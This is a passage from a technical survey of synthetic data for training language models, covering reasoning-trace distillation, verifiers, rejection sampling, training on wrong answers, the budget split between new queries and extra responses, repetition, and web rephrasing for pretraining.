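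In early 2025 two projects showed that a student may need very few long traces. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 and had a Google reasoning model write the traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these traces and extended its reasoning by adding "Wait" where it would have stopped. It scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. Training on the whole pool worked about equally well. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 817 carefully chosen examples, and it also solved more than half of the AIME problems.

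These sets worked partly because the student had already learned a great deal of maths in pretraining. The *LIMO* examples helped the previous generation of Qwen far less. More data can still help. The *OpenThoughts* project later trained a student with only 7 billion parameters on 1.2 million examples and got it to a similar level.

Zhu and colleagues updated the small-set idea with CHIMERA, a dataset of 9,225 problems with solutions averaging about 11,000 words. Their student model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, was already strong, and training it on several larger public datasets made it worse.

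| Training data | Number of problems | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 113,957 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| DeepMath-103K | 103,022 | 60.1% | 59.1% |
| CHIMERA | 9,225 | 86.9% | 70.1% |

Zhu and colleagues suspect that the older data was too easy for this student. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the solutions in both of the larger sets, may also have been too weak a teacher. It scores 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly less than the student did before training. The CHIMERA model also had a round of reinforcement learning, so its gains don't come only from the written solutions.

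Developers can't always get long reasoning traces from the teacher model they would prefer. GPT-5 wrote CHIMERA's problems, but OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning, so an open model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, wrote the solutions.

### Verifiers and their faults

For maths, most pipelines check responses against an answer key. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the recorded one, allowing for different forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. If it fails to recognise an equivalent form, it throws away a good response.

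Checking answers against a key also doesn't show how the model reached them. CommonsenseQA gives five options per question, so a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% right. About 23% of the responses that pass the check would be lucky guesses with invented reasoning. Guessing is much less of a problem when the answer is a long number.

For code, a program runs the response against a set of tests. This check misses any mistake the tests don't cover. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass on 2000, 2023 and 2024, and a test needs to include a year like 1900 or 2100 to expose the mistake. If a model also wrote the tests, it may have overlooked the same case.

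A proof checker is much stricter. The response has to be a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A proof that passes proves the statement as written, so the main risk is an error in translating the original problem into that statement. If the translation accidentally requires a number to be both above 5 and below 3, anything follows from it, and the checker will accept a trivial proof that is useless for training. Most everyday queries have no formal translation.

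When a query has no answer key, a developer can have the teacher answer it several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose the teacher always gives either the right answer or the same wrong one. If it is right 70% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the teacher usually gets right and lowers it on questions the teacher usually gets wrong. It works best when wrong answers differ from each other, because the right answer can then win with well under half the votes. It fails on questions that usually lead the teacher to the same wrong answer, which are often the questions a student model most needs.

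A model can also judge responses, including ones that no program can compare, such as an explanation of a chemical mechanism. Zhu and colleagues used o4-mini to decide whether free-form answers matched the recorded ones. A judge may accept a confident but wrong argument, and it tends to share blind spots with models trained in similar ways. These errors are more serious in reinforcement learning, because the student is rewarded for repeating responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

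### The yield of rejection sampling

Modern pipelines usually generate many responses to each query and keep the ones that pass. The cost depends on the pass rate. Yu and colleagues took 3,000 maths problems and had Qwen3-4B answer each one 16 times, for 48,000 traces. Of these, 22,222 had the right answer:

22,222 ÷ 48,000 = 46%

1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2 generations for each trace kept

At roughly 1,340 tokens each, the 48,000 traces total about 64 million tokens, and the filter discards more than half of the traces. If traces were 9,000 tokens long and the same share passed, each passing trace would require generating about 20,000 tokens.

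Individual problems can differ widely from the average. If the teacher solves one problem 80% of the time and another 10% of the time, 16 attempts at each will yield an average of about 13 correct traces for the first and between one and two for the second. There is an 18.5% chance (0.9¹⁶) of getting none for the second. Rejection sampling therefore shifts the training set towards easy problems, even if the developer starts with an even mix. Capping the number of traces per problem reduces this shift. The developer can also keep sampling the hard problems, which takes an average of ten attempts per correct trace in this example.

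### Training only on wrong answers

All this filtering rests on the assumption that a student learns more from correct traces. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning some students on the 22,222 correct traces and others on the 25,778 wrong ones. Averaged over four student models and the two training losses, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and 94.7% of their improvement over the model before fine-tuning.

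These are the results with the usual loss, again averaged over five maths benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

The penalty for training on wrong traces varies by student model. Llama improved only 79% as much with wrong traces as with correct ones. On tests of science, general knowledge and coding, students trained on wrong traces and those trained on correct ones usually scored within about a point of each other. Results were similar in separate runs that used science questions for training, a different teacher (Google's Gemma 3 12B) or longer traces.

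Yu and colleagues explain this by separating the facts in a trace from the way it reasons. One of their problems asks for the product

8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The wrong trace cancels the same way but starts the count one term too late and gets 503/2. Nearly everything in it is worth imitating, because a trace of 1,340 tokens may contain only a few dozen that depend on the mistake, and the student learns from all the others as well.

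Two further experiments fit this explanation. Students trained on wrong traces got better at the very problems whose wrong answers they had seen. Qwen3-4B rose from 13.1% to 34.6% on them, so it can't have been memorising the answers. In the other experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on 444 problems that it already solved at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. (They also found that the number of distinct problems mattered little when the number of traces stayed the same.)

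Wrong traces help most when correct ones are scarce. With 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.4%. Adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised its score to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

Earlier work supports this. *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on traces with wrong answers lowered a student model's accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling the steps lowered it much more. In the *s1* dataset, only a little over half of the traces had the right answer. *OpenThoughts* tested several ways of filtering answers and left filtering out of its final recipe because it gave no clear gain.

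The finding has a narrow scope. The students had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and started out poor at maths. One teacher, with 4 billion parameters, wrote most of the traces, and nearly all the queries were maths problems. Many of the wrong traces were almost right, as in the example, so the experiment mainly shows that students can learn despite isolated mistakes. It doesn't show that they can learn from a confused argument.

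The two training sets also differed in ways that favour the wrong traces. The set of wrong traces was 16% larger, and it contained a larger share of hard problems, because a teacher makes most of its mistakes on those. The benefit of training on more hard problems could have masked some harm from the errors.

### Where correctness should still matter

If this explanation is right, errors matter more when they make up more of the response. A response that consists only of a wrong answer teaches the student nothing useful. Likewise, a response that gives the wrong dose of a drug trains the student to write that dose, even if the reasoning around it is good. The October study didn't test this directly, since maths problems require few facts that a student doesn't already know.

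In reinforcement learning, the verifier's result is the only training signal, so a wrong answer key harms training no matter how good the reasoning is.

Correct answers don't guarantee good responses either. Every hinted trace in the experiment by Lee and colleagues had the right answer, yet training on them lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 16 points. In the October study, training on traces that all had the wrong answer lowered most students' scores by about a point. The two experiments used different students, but the contrast suggests that how a trace reaches its answer matters more than whether the answer is right, at least in maths.

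A model's reasoning can also get worse while its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines the reasoning of medical models step by step before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the original model's clearly judged steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% for the distilled model. Checking only the final answers would have missed these errors, which could mislead a doctor who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

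### When the teacher belongs to someone else

Companies that sell access to strong models restrict how customers can use them to train other models. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own the outputs but may not use the service to train competing models unless Anthropic approves. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 also gives customers ownership of the output but bars them from using it to develop competing models, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain a similar ban.

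Much depends on what counts as competing. A company that sells a general chatbot clearly competes with OpenAI, but a shop that trains a small model to sort its own customer emails hardly does. Many developers avoid the question by using open models as teachers, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows distillation.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had been extracting their models' abilities by querying the models in bulk. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese labs. That is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six distilled models.

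In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies called distillation a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale of the extraction, the unauthorised access and the breach of the American companies' terms.

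Some details of the advisory are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the original versions of both, so it could only have contributed to later updates. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so using it as a teacher needs no special access. These points are a reason to treat the lists with some care, but they don't refute the main allegation.

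China rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes a foreign ministry statement urging the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

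The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and "subtly alter" the responses those accounts receive. The October study suggests that wrong final answers alone would do little to make those responses less useful for training models to reason. Damaging the reasoning would probably work better, but any honest customer mistaken for a distiller would then get worse answers too.

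## Dividing a budget between new queries and more responses

A developer with 1,000 queries and a budget of 10,000 model calls could generate ten responses to each query or use some of the calls to write new queries. In the broadest experiment on this choice, more responses worked better when the budget was small relative to the number of queries, and new queries worked better when it was large. Later experiments, most of them on long reasoning traces, had different results. In some, the split made no difference, and in others, adding queries worked better even when each query had only a few responses.

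### The Scale AI experiment

The MetaMath researchers had compared new solutions with reworded and inverted questions, but only for maths and from one set of seeds. In 2024, Chan and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran a broader experiment that varied the number of seeds and the size of the budget on three tasks. The tasks were GSM8K, Spider, in which a model turns a question into SQL (the standard language for querying databases), and ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

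One study compared generating new answers to the seed questions, rewording the questions while keeping the same final answer, and generating new questions with different final answers.

A new answer costs one call to a model. A reworded or new question costs two, one to write it and one to answer it. (This count apparently leaves out the check that a new question is answerable.) Chan and colleagues describe the developer's position with a budget ratio:

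budget ratio = calls available ÷ seed questions

Each call produces one answer, so the ratio is also the number of answers per question the developer could get by using the whole budget on answers.

Chan and colleagues started with seed sets of 100 questions, 1,000 questions, or all the training questions they used for the task (7,500 for GSM8K, 7,000 for Spider and 3,000 for ARC-C). They used each strategy to generate training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples from each seed set, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each training set.

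### Two budgets for the same 1,000 questions

A budget of 10,000 model calls for 1,000 GSM8K questions, a budget ratio of 10, can produce either 10,000 new answers to those questions or 5,000 new questions with one answer each. The student model scored 47.5% after training on the new answers and 43.0% after training on the new questions and their answers.

With 50,000 calls the ratio is 50, and the budget covers either 50,000 answers or 25,000 new questions. The new questions now give the better result, 56.5% against 53.7%. Increasing the budget fivefold added 13.5 points when it was spent on new questions and 6.2 points when it was spent on answers.

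| Test, with 1,000 seeds | 10,000 calls on answers | 10,000 calls on new questions | 50,000 calls on answers | 50,000 calls on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 43.0% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Spider | 63.3% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| ARC-C | 72.1% | 71.1% | 73.4% | 74.0% |

On Spider, adding new questions already worked better than adding responses at the smaller budget. On ARC-C, the differences were about a point or less, so the choice hardly mattered.

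The result also depends on whether the comparison holds cost or the number of examples fixed. With 10,000 GSM8K examples each, and ignoring the cost of writing questions, training on new answers gave 47.5%, reworded questions 48.2% and new questions 48.9%. At 50,000 examples the scores were 53.7%, 55.0% and 61.3%. New answers did best on GSM8K at the small budget because they were half the price.

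That price is out of date for long reasoning traces. A 100-token question adds about 1% to the cost of a 9,000-token response, so a developer who pays by the token can buy almost as many answers to new questions as extra answers to existing ones. In the Magpie experiment, writing 3 million queries took about 3% of the total computing time. The switch to new questions should therefore come earlier. Screening makes new questions more expensive, since a developer who tests each one with eight attempts pays for eight responses. The developer can recover some of that cost by adding the correct attempts to the training set.

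### Where the switch comes

Chan and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the budget ratio at which new questions start to help more than new answers. With 100 seeds, this ratio was between 27 and 51, depending on the task. With 1,000 seeds it was 17.6 on average, and with the full sets it was 16.4. For a different student model, Mistral 7B, it was 12 with 1,000 GSM8K seeds.

These averages cover a wide range. With 1,000 seeds, the switch for Llama 2 7B came anywhere between 8 and 26 calls per seed. For 7,500 seeds, a ratio of 16.4 means 123,000 calls, which is more than the largest generated training set, so that estimate depends partly on extrapolating the fitted curve. The two strategies also perform similarly near the switch. With 7,500 GSM8K seeds and 100,000 calls, the student scored 65.8% with new answers and 66.5% with new questions.

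The curves build on the idea that each extra example from the same seed is worth less than the one before. With S seeds and Q generated examples, the formula treats the data as if it had an effective size of

S + S · R · (1 − e^(−(Q/S)/R))^β

The constant β sets the shape of the curve, and R sets how long a seed stays useful. As Q grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the effective size levels off at S · (1 + R). On GSM8K, the fitted R was 27 for new answers, 79 for reworded questions and 386 for new questions. On ARC-C it was 53, 11 and 81, so the gains from rewording leveled off soonest there. These constants are rough, because the printed formula doesn't reproduce all the measured accuracies, and Chan and colleagues fitted it to the best score reached so far at each size, which removes any declines.

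With 100 Spider seed questions, the student model reached 49.3% when trained on 10,000 new answers, or 100 per question, but 40.7% with 1,000 answers per question. It reached 71.2% when trained on new questions based on the same 100 seeds.

More human-written seed questions greatly reduced the synthetic data needed. On GSM8K, the student reached 52.8% accuracy with 7,500 seeds and 10,000 new answers, fewer than two per question. With only 100 seeds, the student needed 100,000 new questions, which took 200,000 calls, to reach 53.5%.

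Another advantage of new answers is that the developer can check them if the seed questions came with known answers. Chan and colleagues filtered responses this way on Spider and found no significant improvement. The teacher failed on about 10% of the questions, so the filter removed those questions entirely, which made the responses cleaner but the queries less varied.

### Later experiments

Most later experiments hold the number of responses fixed and vary the number of queries they cover. The October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues that also trained students on wrong answers found no difference between many problems and few. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) found little difference with only 50 traces. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a clear advantage for more tasks in competitive programming, and *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur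 and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for mathematical proofs. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) got its best results from three solutions per problem.

*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compares model-written queries with existing ones for languages other than English, but does not vary the number of responses per query.

| Work | Student, teacher and task | Budget | Division (queries × responses) | Result |
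|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, taught by QwQ-32B-Preview; competition maths | 50 traces | 10 × 5, 25 × 2, 50 × 1 | 21.2%, 20.9%, 19.3% |
| Ju and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on OpenThoughts 3 solutions; maths | 300 solutions | 300 × 1, then 150 × 2 to 60 × 5 | Best at 100 × 3, if selected for variety |
| *X-Coder* | Competitive programming | 64,000 solutions | 64,000 × 1, 16,000 × 4, 8,000 × 8 | More tasks better |
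| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, taught by DeepSeek-Math-V2; proofs | 4,300 or 7,500 proofs | 4,300 problems with one proof each, or with 1.7 on average | One proof each better |
| Yu and colleagues | Four students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, taught by Qwen3-4B; maths | 64,000 attempts | From 500 × 128 to 16,000 × 4 | No difference |
| Miranda and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B, with three teachers; German, Arabic, Indonesian | 10,000 pairs | New queries, or responses to existing or translated ones | Depends on the language |

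Yu and colleagues tried six ways of dividing the same total of 64,000 attempts between more problems and more attempts per problem, and kept only the correct traces. For three of the four student models, the average over five maths benchmarks varied by at most 0.6 points across the six divisions. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did best with the fewest problems, averaging 28.0%, compared with 26.8% with 16,000 problems. The divisions may have left different numbers of correct traces, since easier problems yield more of them.

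The differences in the experiment by Du and colleagues are also small. The most repetitive set, with ten problems, scored highest, but other changes to the 50 traces moved the score by similar amounts. All three divisions scored between 33.2% and 33.6% when the most common of 64 answers to each test problem was used.

Qu and colleagues show in QED-Nano that their smaller training set was better than the larger one, but the two sets differed in two ways. The smaller set had one proof for each problem, all of them correct, while the larger set included flawed proofs. We can't tell from this comparison which difference made the smaller set better. Wrong final answers did little harm in the October study, but flawed arguments may do more harm when the whole task is to write a sound proof.

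The disagreement between X-Coder and the October study is the hardest to dismiss. Both used about the same number of responses, and X-Coder's worst division of the budget had 8,000 tasks, 16 times as many queries as Yu and colleagues needed.

### A way of working, or something to know

This may be because the students needed different training data. A student that has already learned the mathematics may only need to learn to reason at length, which any set of good traces can teach. If a student lacks particular knowledge, the data has to supply it, and more queries cover more of it.

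The October study supports the first half of this, since Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each gained about as much from problems they could already solve as from random ones.

Du and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the problems the same and changing who solved them. After training on 50 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, Qwen2.5-32B scored 19.3% on 256 recent competition problems. They also had experienced competition solvers write long, detailed solutions to the same 50 problems. Models trained on four successive versions of these solutions scored between 3.9% and 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt (5.4%). The models evidently learned very little from the problems themselves. Twenty of the model-written traces were enough to reach 17.1%, so it makes sense that dividing 50 traces in different ways changed almost nothing.

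This only works if the model already has the ability. The same traces did not help the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Yu and colleagues did get large gains from student models that small, but they used tens of thousands of attempts.

The second half of the explanation fits Chan and colleagues' results and X-Coder's. Llama 2 7B did badly on GSM8K before training, so it had a lot to learn. Spider covers 200 databases in 138 subject areas, and 100 questions can't cover most of them. A programming contest problem often depends on a particular algorithm, and *X-Coder* attributes its result to broader coverage of algorithms. But the explanation was made after the fact, and the studies differ in student, teacher, task and response length. A clean test would train one student on the same splits between queries and responses, in a subject it knows and in one it doesn't.

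### How much the responses differ

A second response to a query is only worth generating if it contains something that the first one doesn't. Ju and colleagues examined this in OpenThoughts 3, which has 16 solutions to each of 53,125 maths problems. They took 10,000 of the problems and kept 1,600 that were clear and had at least ten complete solutions. A model classified the solutions to 58% of these problems as all following essentially the same strategy.

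To find the exceptions, they had a model summarise each solution in three to five steps and turned each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between a shorter solution A, with m steps, and a longer solution B is

D(A, B) = (1/m) · Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the steps of A and B, and the cosine is 1 when two steps mean the same thing. The measure matches each step of A with its nearest step in B, so a solution that just restates another in more detail gets a distance near zero. Ju and colleagues used this measure first to choose problems with at least one unusual solution, and then to choose solutions that were far apart.

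They trained Qwen3-4B on 300 examples at a time and measured its pass@16 on the hardest level of MATH-500.

| 300 training examples | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one solution each | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three selected solutions each | 77.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 78.4% |
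| 100 selected problems, three selected solutions each | 79.3% |

Three random solutions per problem were no better than one. Results improved when the researchers selected for variety, and choosing the problems mattered more than choosing among their solutions. With selection, two solutions per problem gave 78.0%, three gave 79.3%, four gave 79.1% and five gave 78.5%. Three scored highest, but the hardest level has only 134 problems, so the whole range from 77.4% to 79.3% is a difference of two or three problems.

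The twelve-teacher experiment is consistent with this, since responses from different models differ more than repeated attempts by one. Chan and colleagues also report that training on repeated questions became less effective when they reduced the randomness in the teacher's answers. A short database query has a limited number of correct forms, so most of 1,000 answers to the same question must be near copies. A maths trace of more than 1,000 tokens can vary far more, which may be why Yu and colleagues saw no harm from 128 attempts per problem.

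### The size of the budget

By the Scale AI rule, 128 responses per problem should be well past the point where new questions are better. If about 46% of the attempts were correct, as in another experiment in the October study, the training set still had about 59 responses for each of the 500 problems. The experiment showed no loss, which contradicts a fixed threshold. X-Coder also contradicts it, because 64,000 tasks with one solution each beat 16,000 with four, and four is far below the number at which the rule favors new questions.

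Part of the second contradiction comes from a difference in counting. X-Coder compares equal numbers of solutions and leaves out the cost of writing the tasks. If Chan and colleagues' results are counted the same way, new questions did better than new answers in most cases, and in all nine combinations of task and seed set at 100,000 examples.

Training has its own budget, the number of times the student updates its weights. A developer can use those updates on new examples or on repeating the same ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two with the number of updates fixed. Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B both scored higher on two sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA when trained on fewer examples repeated more often than on more examples seen fewer times.

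Ju and colleagues' results include a similar comparison. Training for 12 passes on 300 random examples gave 77.2%, and training for one pass on 3,600 different examples (all 16 solutions to 225 problems) gave 77.8%. The number of updates was the same, and the extra data made almost no difference.

This could help explain the flat results with long traces. If a student gains as much from a second pass over a trace as from a new one, it won't matter whether the new one comes from an old problem. An extra pass also takes only training time and no calls to the teacher. Repetition clearly has limits, though, because the Spider scores collapsed when 100,000 examples came from 100 questions.

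### Distance between training and test

A training set can also look better because it resembles the test. Chan and colleagues took their seeds and their test questions from the same three datasets, so every new question resembled the test questions. New questions in the same style cover more of the test, which extra answers to existing questions cannot do. SynthLLM's recombined concepts kept raising accuracy up to 150 questions per document, and they may have had a similar advantage on school and competition maths.

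Yu and colleagues trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on five others. Their tests were further from the training data, and the choice of problems mattered less. But X-Coder trained on synthetic tasks and tested on real contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and adding tasks still worked better than adding responses. The distance between training and test problems therefore can't be the main reason those two studies' results differ. It may well explain some of the difference between the October study and the Scale AI one, whose seeds closely matched its tests.

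### When the model has to write the queries

New queries are worth generating only if the model can write them well. Weak models wrote poor new questions in Chan and colleagues' experiments, and Miranda and colleagues found something similar with strong models in languages they handle less well.

Miranda and colleagues generated 10,000 query-response pairs in each of three ways. The teacher wrote both query and response from a few examples, translated English queries and answered them, or answered existing queries in the target language. In German, writing new pairs gave the highest score for all three teachers. In Arabic and Indonesian, translated or existing queries did better than new pairs in all six combinations of teacher and language, though in one the difference was very small. They suspect that the examples the teachers imitated were better in German.

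The size of the differences varied greatly by teacher. With Cohere's Aya Expanse as the teacher, answering existing Indonesian queries scored 1.61 and writing new pairs scored 0.04, on a scale where 0 is average. In Arabic, the same teacher did worst when it answered existing queries. The score combines the student's results on tests of culture, chat and maths with measures of the data, including how varied the queries are, so it doesn't only reflect what the student learned.

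### If reinforcement learning comes next

Collecting many teacher responses to the same query can be useful even if the student will later produce thousands of its own in reinforcement learning. The teacher's responses can turn a problem that the student always fails into one that it sometimes solves and can therefore learn from.

*CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a small test of this on 90 problems in combinatorics and probability. QwQ-32B wrote ten correct solutions to each, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a student model on between one and ten solutions per problem. They called a problem solvable if the student got it right at least once in 16 attempts. Some problems became solvable only when the student trained on more solutions. The sets with more solutions were also larger, and the student was tested on the same problems it trained on, though the solutions ran to about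 10,000 tokens, which makes simple memorising difficult.

Ju and colleagues checked whether the advantage survived reinforcement learning on old AIME problems. Afterward, the student that had started with three selected solutions per problem solved 61.2% of the hard MATH problems on a single attempt, compared with 56.7% for the student that had started with one random solution per problem. The gap grew from 3.4 points to 4.5. Because the comparison is between selected and random problems, the selection of problems may explain some of the lead.

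In reinforcement learning, the budget must also be divided between problems and attempts. In one step, 1,024 attempts could cover 256 problems four times or 64 problems 16 times. If a student solves each problem 20% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8⁴, or 41%, with four attempts and 0.8¹⁶, or 3%, with 16. Qu and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16 attempts and chose 16, partly because it left only 2% to 3% of problems without a success. They found that more attempts per problem helped as long as training included enough passes over the data.

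### Choosing a division

The most general advice is to answer every good human-written query before using a model to write new ones. After that, the choice between new queries and more responses depends mainly on the responses.

If they are short and the seeds resemble the eventual test, the Scale AI numbers are the best guide. With 1,000 seeds, adding answers is the better use of the budget up to about ten per question, and adding new questions is better beyond about 20. With only 100 seeds, the switch to new questions comes later, at 30 to 50 answers per question. It comes sooner on a task like Spider, where the correct answers to a question are nearly identical.

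If the responses are long reasoning traces and the student model already knows the subject, the division may hardly matter, and the developer can choose the cheaper or safer option. This is often a few hundred or a few thousand problems with known answers, since the developer doesn't have to check whether each problem is sound. Two to four solutions per problem are worth keeping if they really differ, especially before reinforcement learning. For subjects with many separate techniques, such as competitive programming, it is better to have more queries with one response each. In a language or subject where the available models write poor queries, existing or translated queries are safer.

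A trial run can settle doubtful cases, but it has to keep the same ratio of calls to seeds as the full run. On GSM8K with 1,000 seeds, accuracy was 30.1% with new answers and 30.5% with new questions at 1,000 examples, but the gap was 7.6 points at 50,000 examples. A better trial for 1,000 seeds and 50,000 calls would use 100 seeds and 5,000 calls. In Chan and colleagues' data, the same method wins in that smaller run as in the full run on all three tasks, although its margins on GSM8K and ARC-C are a point or less.

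The thresholds come from one study of two 7-billion-parameter students, and no student of known size in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters. The largest of these experiments to vary the number of responses per query used only 100,000 examples, whereas K2-Horizon's solutions cover about 250 million maths problems. Those solutions average 4,800 tokens per problem, which is probably only one or two solutions each.

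## Stretching web text for pretraining

New queries and extra responses mostly serve post-training. For pretraining, developers have to get more out of the documents themselves. As before, α is the human text available divided by the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, and a run is data-bound when α is below 1. Reaching the recommended amount then takes 1/α passes over the text. For example, a model with 400 million parameters calls for about 8 billion tokens, so a developer who has only 0.8 billion has α = 0.1 and needs ten passes. The recommended amount grows with the square root of compute, so α falls slowly after text runs out, and bringing it from 1 down to 0.25 takes 16 times the compute.

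### Training on the same text again

Repeating the text is the simplest remedy, and up to about four passes barely reduces quality. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes. Their largest model, after four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Four passes is what α = 0.25 requires, so repetition alone could supply enough text for a 16-fold increase in compute, or a little under two years of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year. Epoch's estimate of the effective stock already includes most of this gain.

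Beyond four passes the returns fall. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same performance:

effective tokens = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. A token loses roughly a fifteenth of its remaining value with each repetition.

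| Passes | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 U | 97% of a fresh one |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 91% |
| 10 | 7.8 U | 75% |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 36% |

However many passes the developer adds, the effective amount can't exceed 16 times the distinct text.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that an extra pass never does harm. In practice, loss on unseen text can start rising partway through training, as it did in the runs with 44 passes. In September 2026, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. Suppose a model that trains four times on 1 billion tokens does as well as one trained once on 3.4 billion. Its 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.8. They found that a token in the second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of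 a fresh one. The average then falls to a half after roughly

2.7 · (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

where the training tokens include the repeats. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter this comes to between five and six passes, and at 300 to between ten and eleven. The older formula puts the same point at about 25 passes.

Overtraining therefore makes repetition more useful, which helps companies that train small models on a lot of text. Repetition becomes less useful as the model grows and the text stays the same. The best number of passes over a fixed dataset fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a model that saw the same text only once. For 0.5 billion tokens of text, they predicted that the best model would have 164 million parameters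 and make 5.3 passes, after which any way of using more compute would raise the loss. If that holds at larger sizes, a fixed pool of text limits how large a model is worth training. The main experiments behind these formulas used models of at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger ones.

Repetition works better when the repeats are spread out, since replaying the same portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss considerably. Developers can also get more out of a limited text supply without generating any. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of training tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, get more from repeated data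 than models that predict the next token.

### Rewriting the web

Rephrasing web pages lets a model train on the same content several times without repeating the same words. In 2024 Maini and colleagues proposed Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), in which a fairly small model rewrites web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. A new model then trains on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The page supplies the facts, so the rewriting model doesn't need to contain much knowledge and can run with little compute.

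*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that WRAP made pretraining more than three times as fast. It also describes how Nvidia refined the idea for its Nemotron-CC dataset, using classifiers to select good pages and a variety of prompts to rewrite them. The rewrites of the best pages come to 1.5 trillion tokens. BeyondWeb extends the idea with more kinds of rewriting, including changes of format, a more pedagogical tone and denser text.

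DatologyAI compared these datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each. In the mixtures with a public synthetic dataset, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection.

| Training data | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 56.6% |
| With WRAP's question-and-answer rewrites | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia, a set of generated textbooks and stories | 58.6% |
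| With rewrites from Nemotron-CC | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

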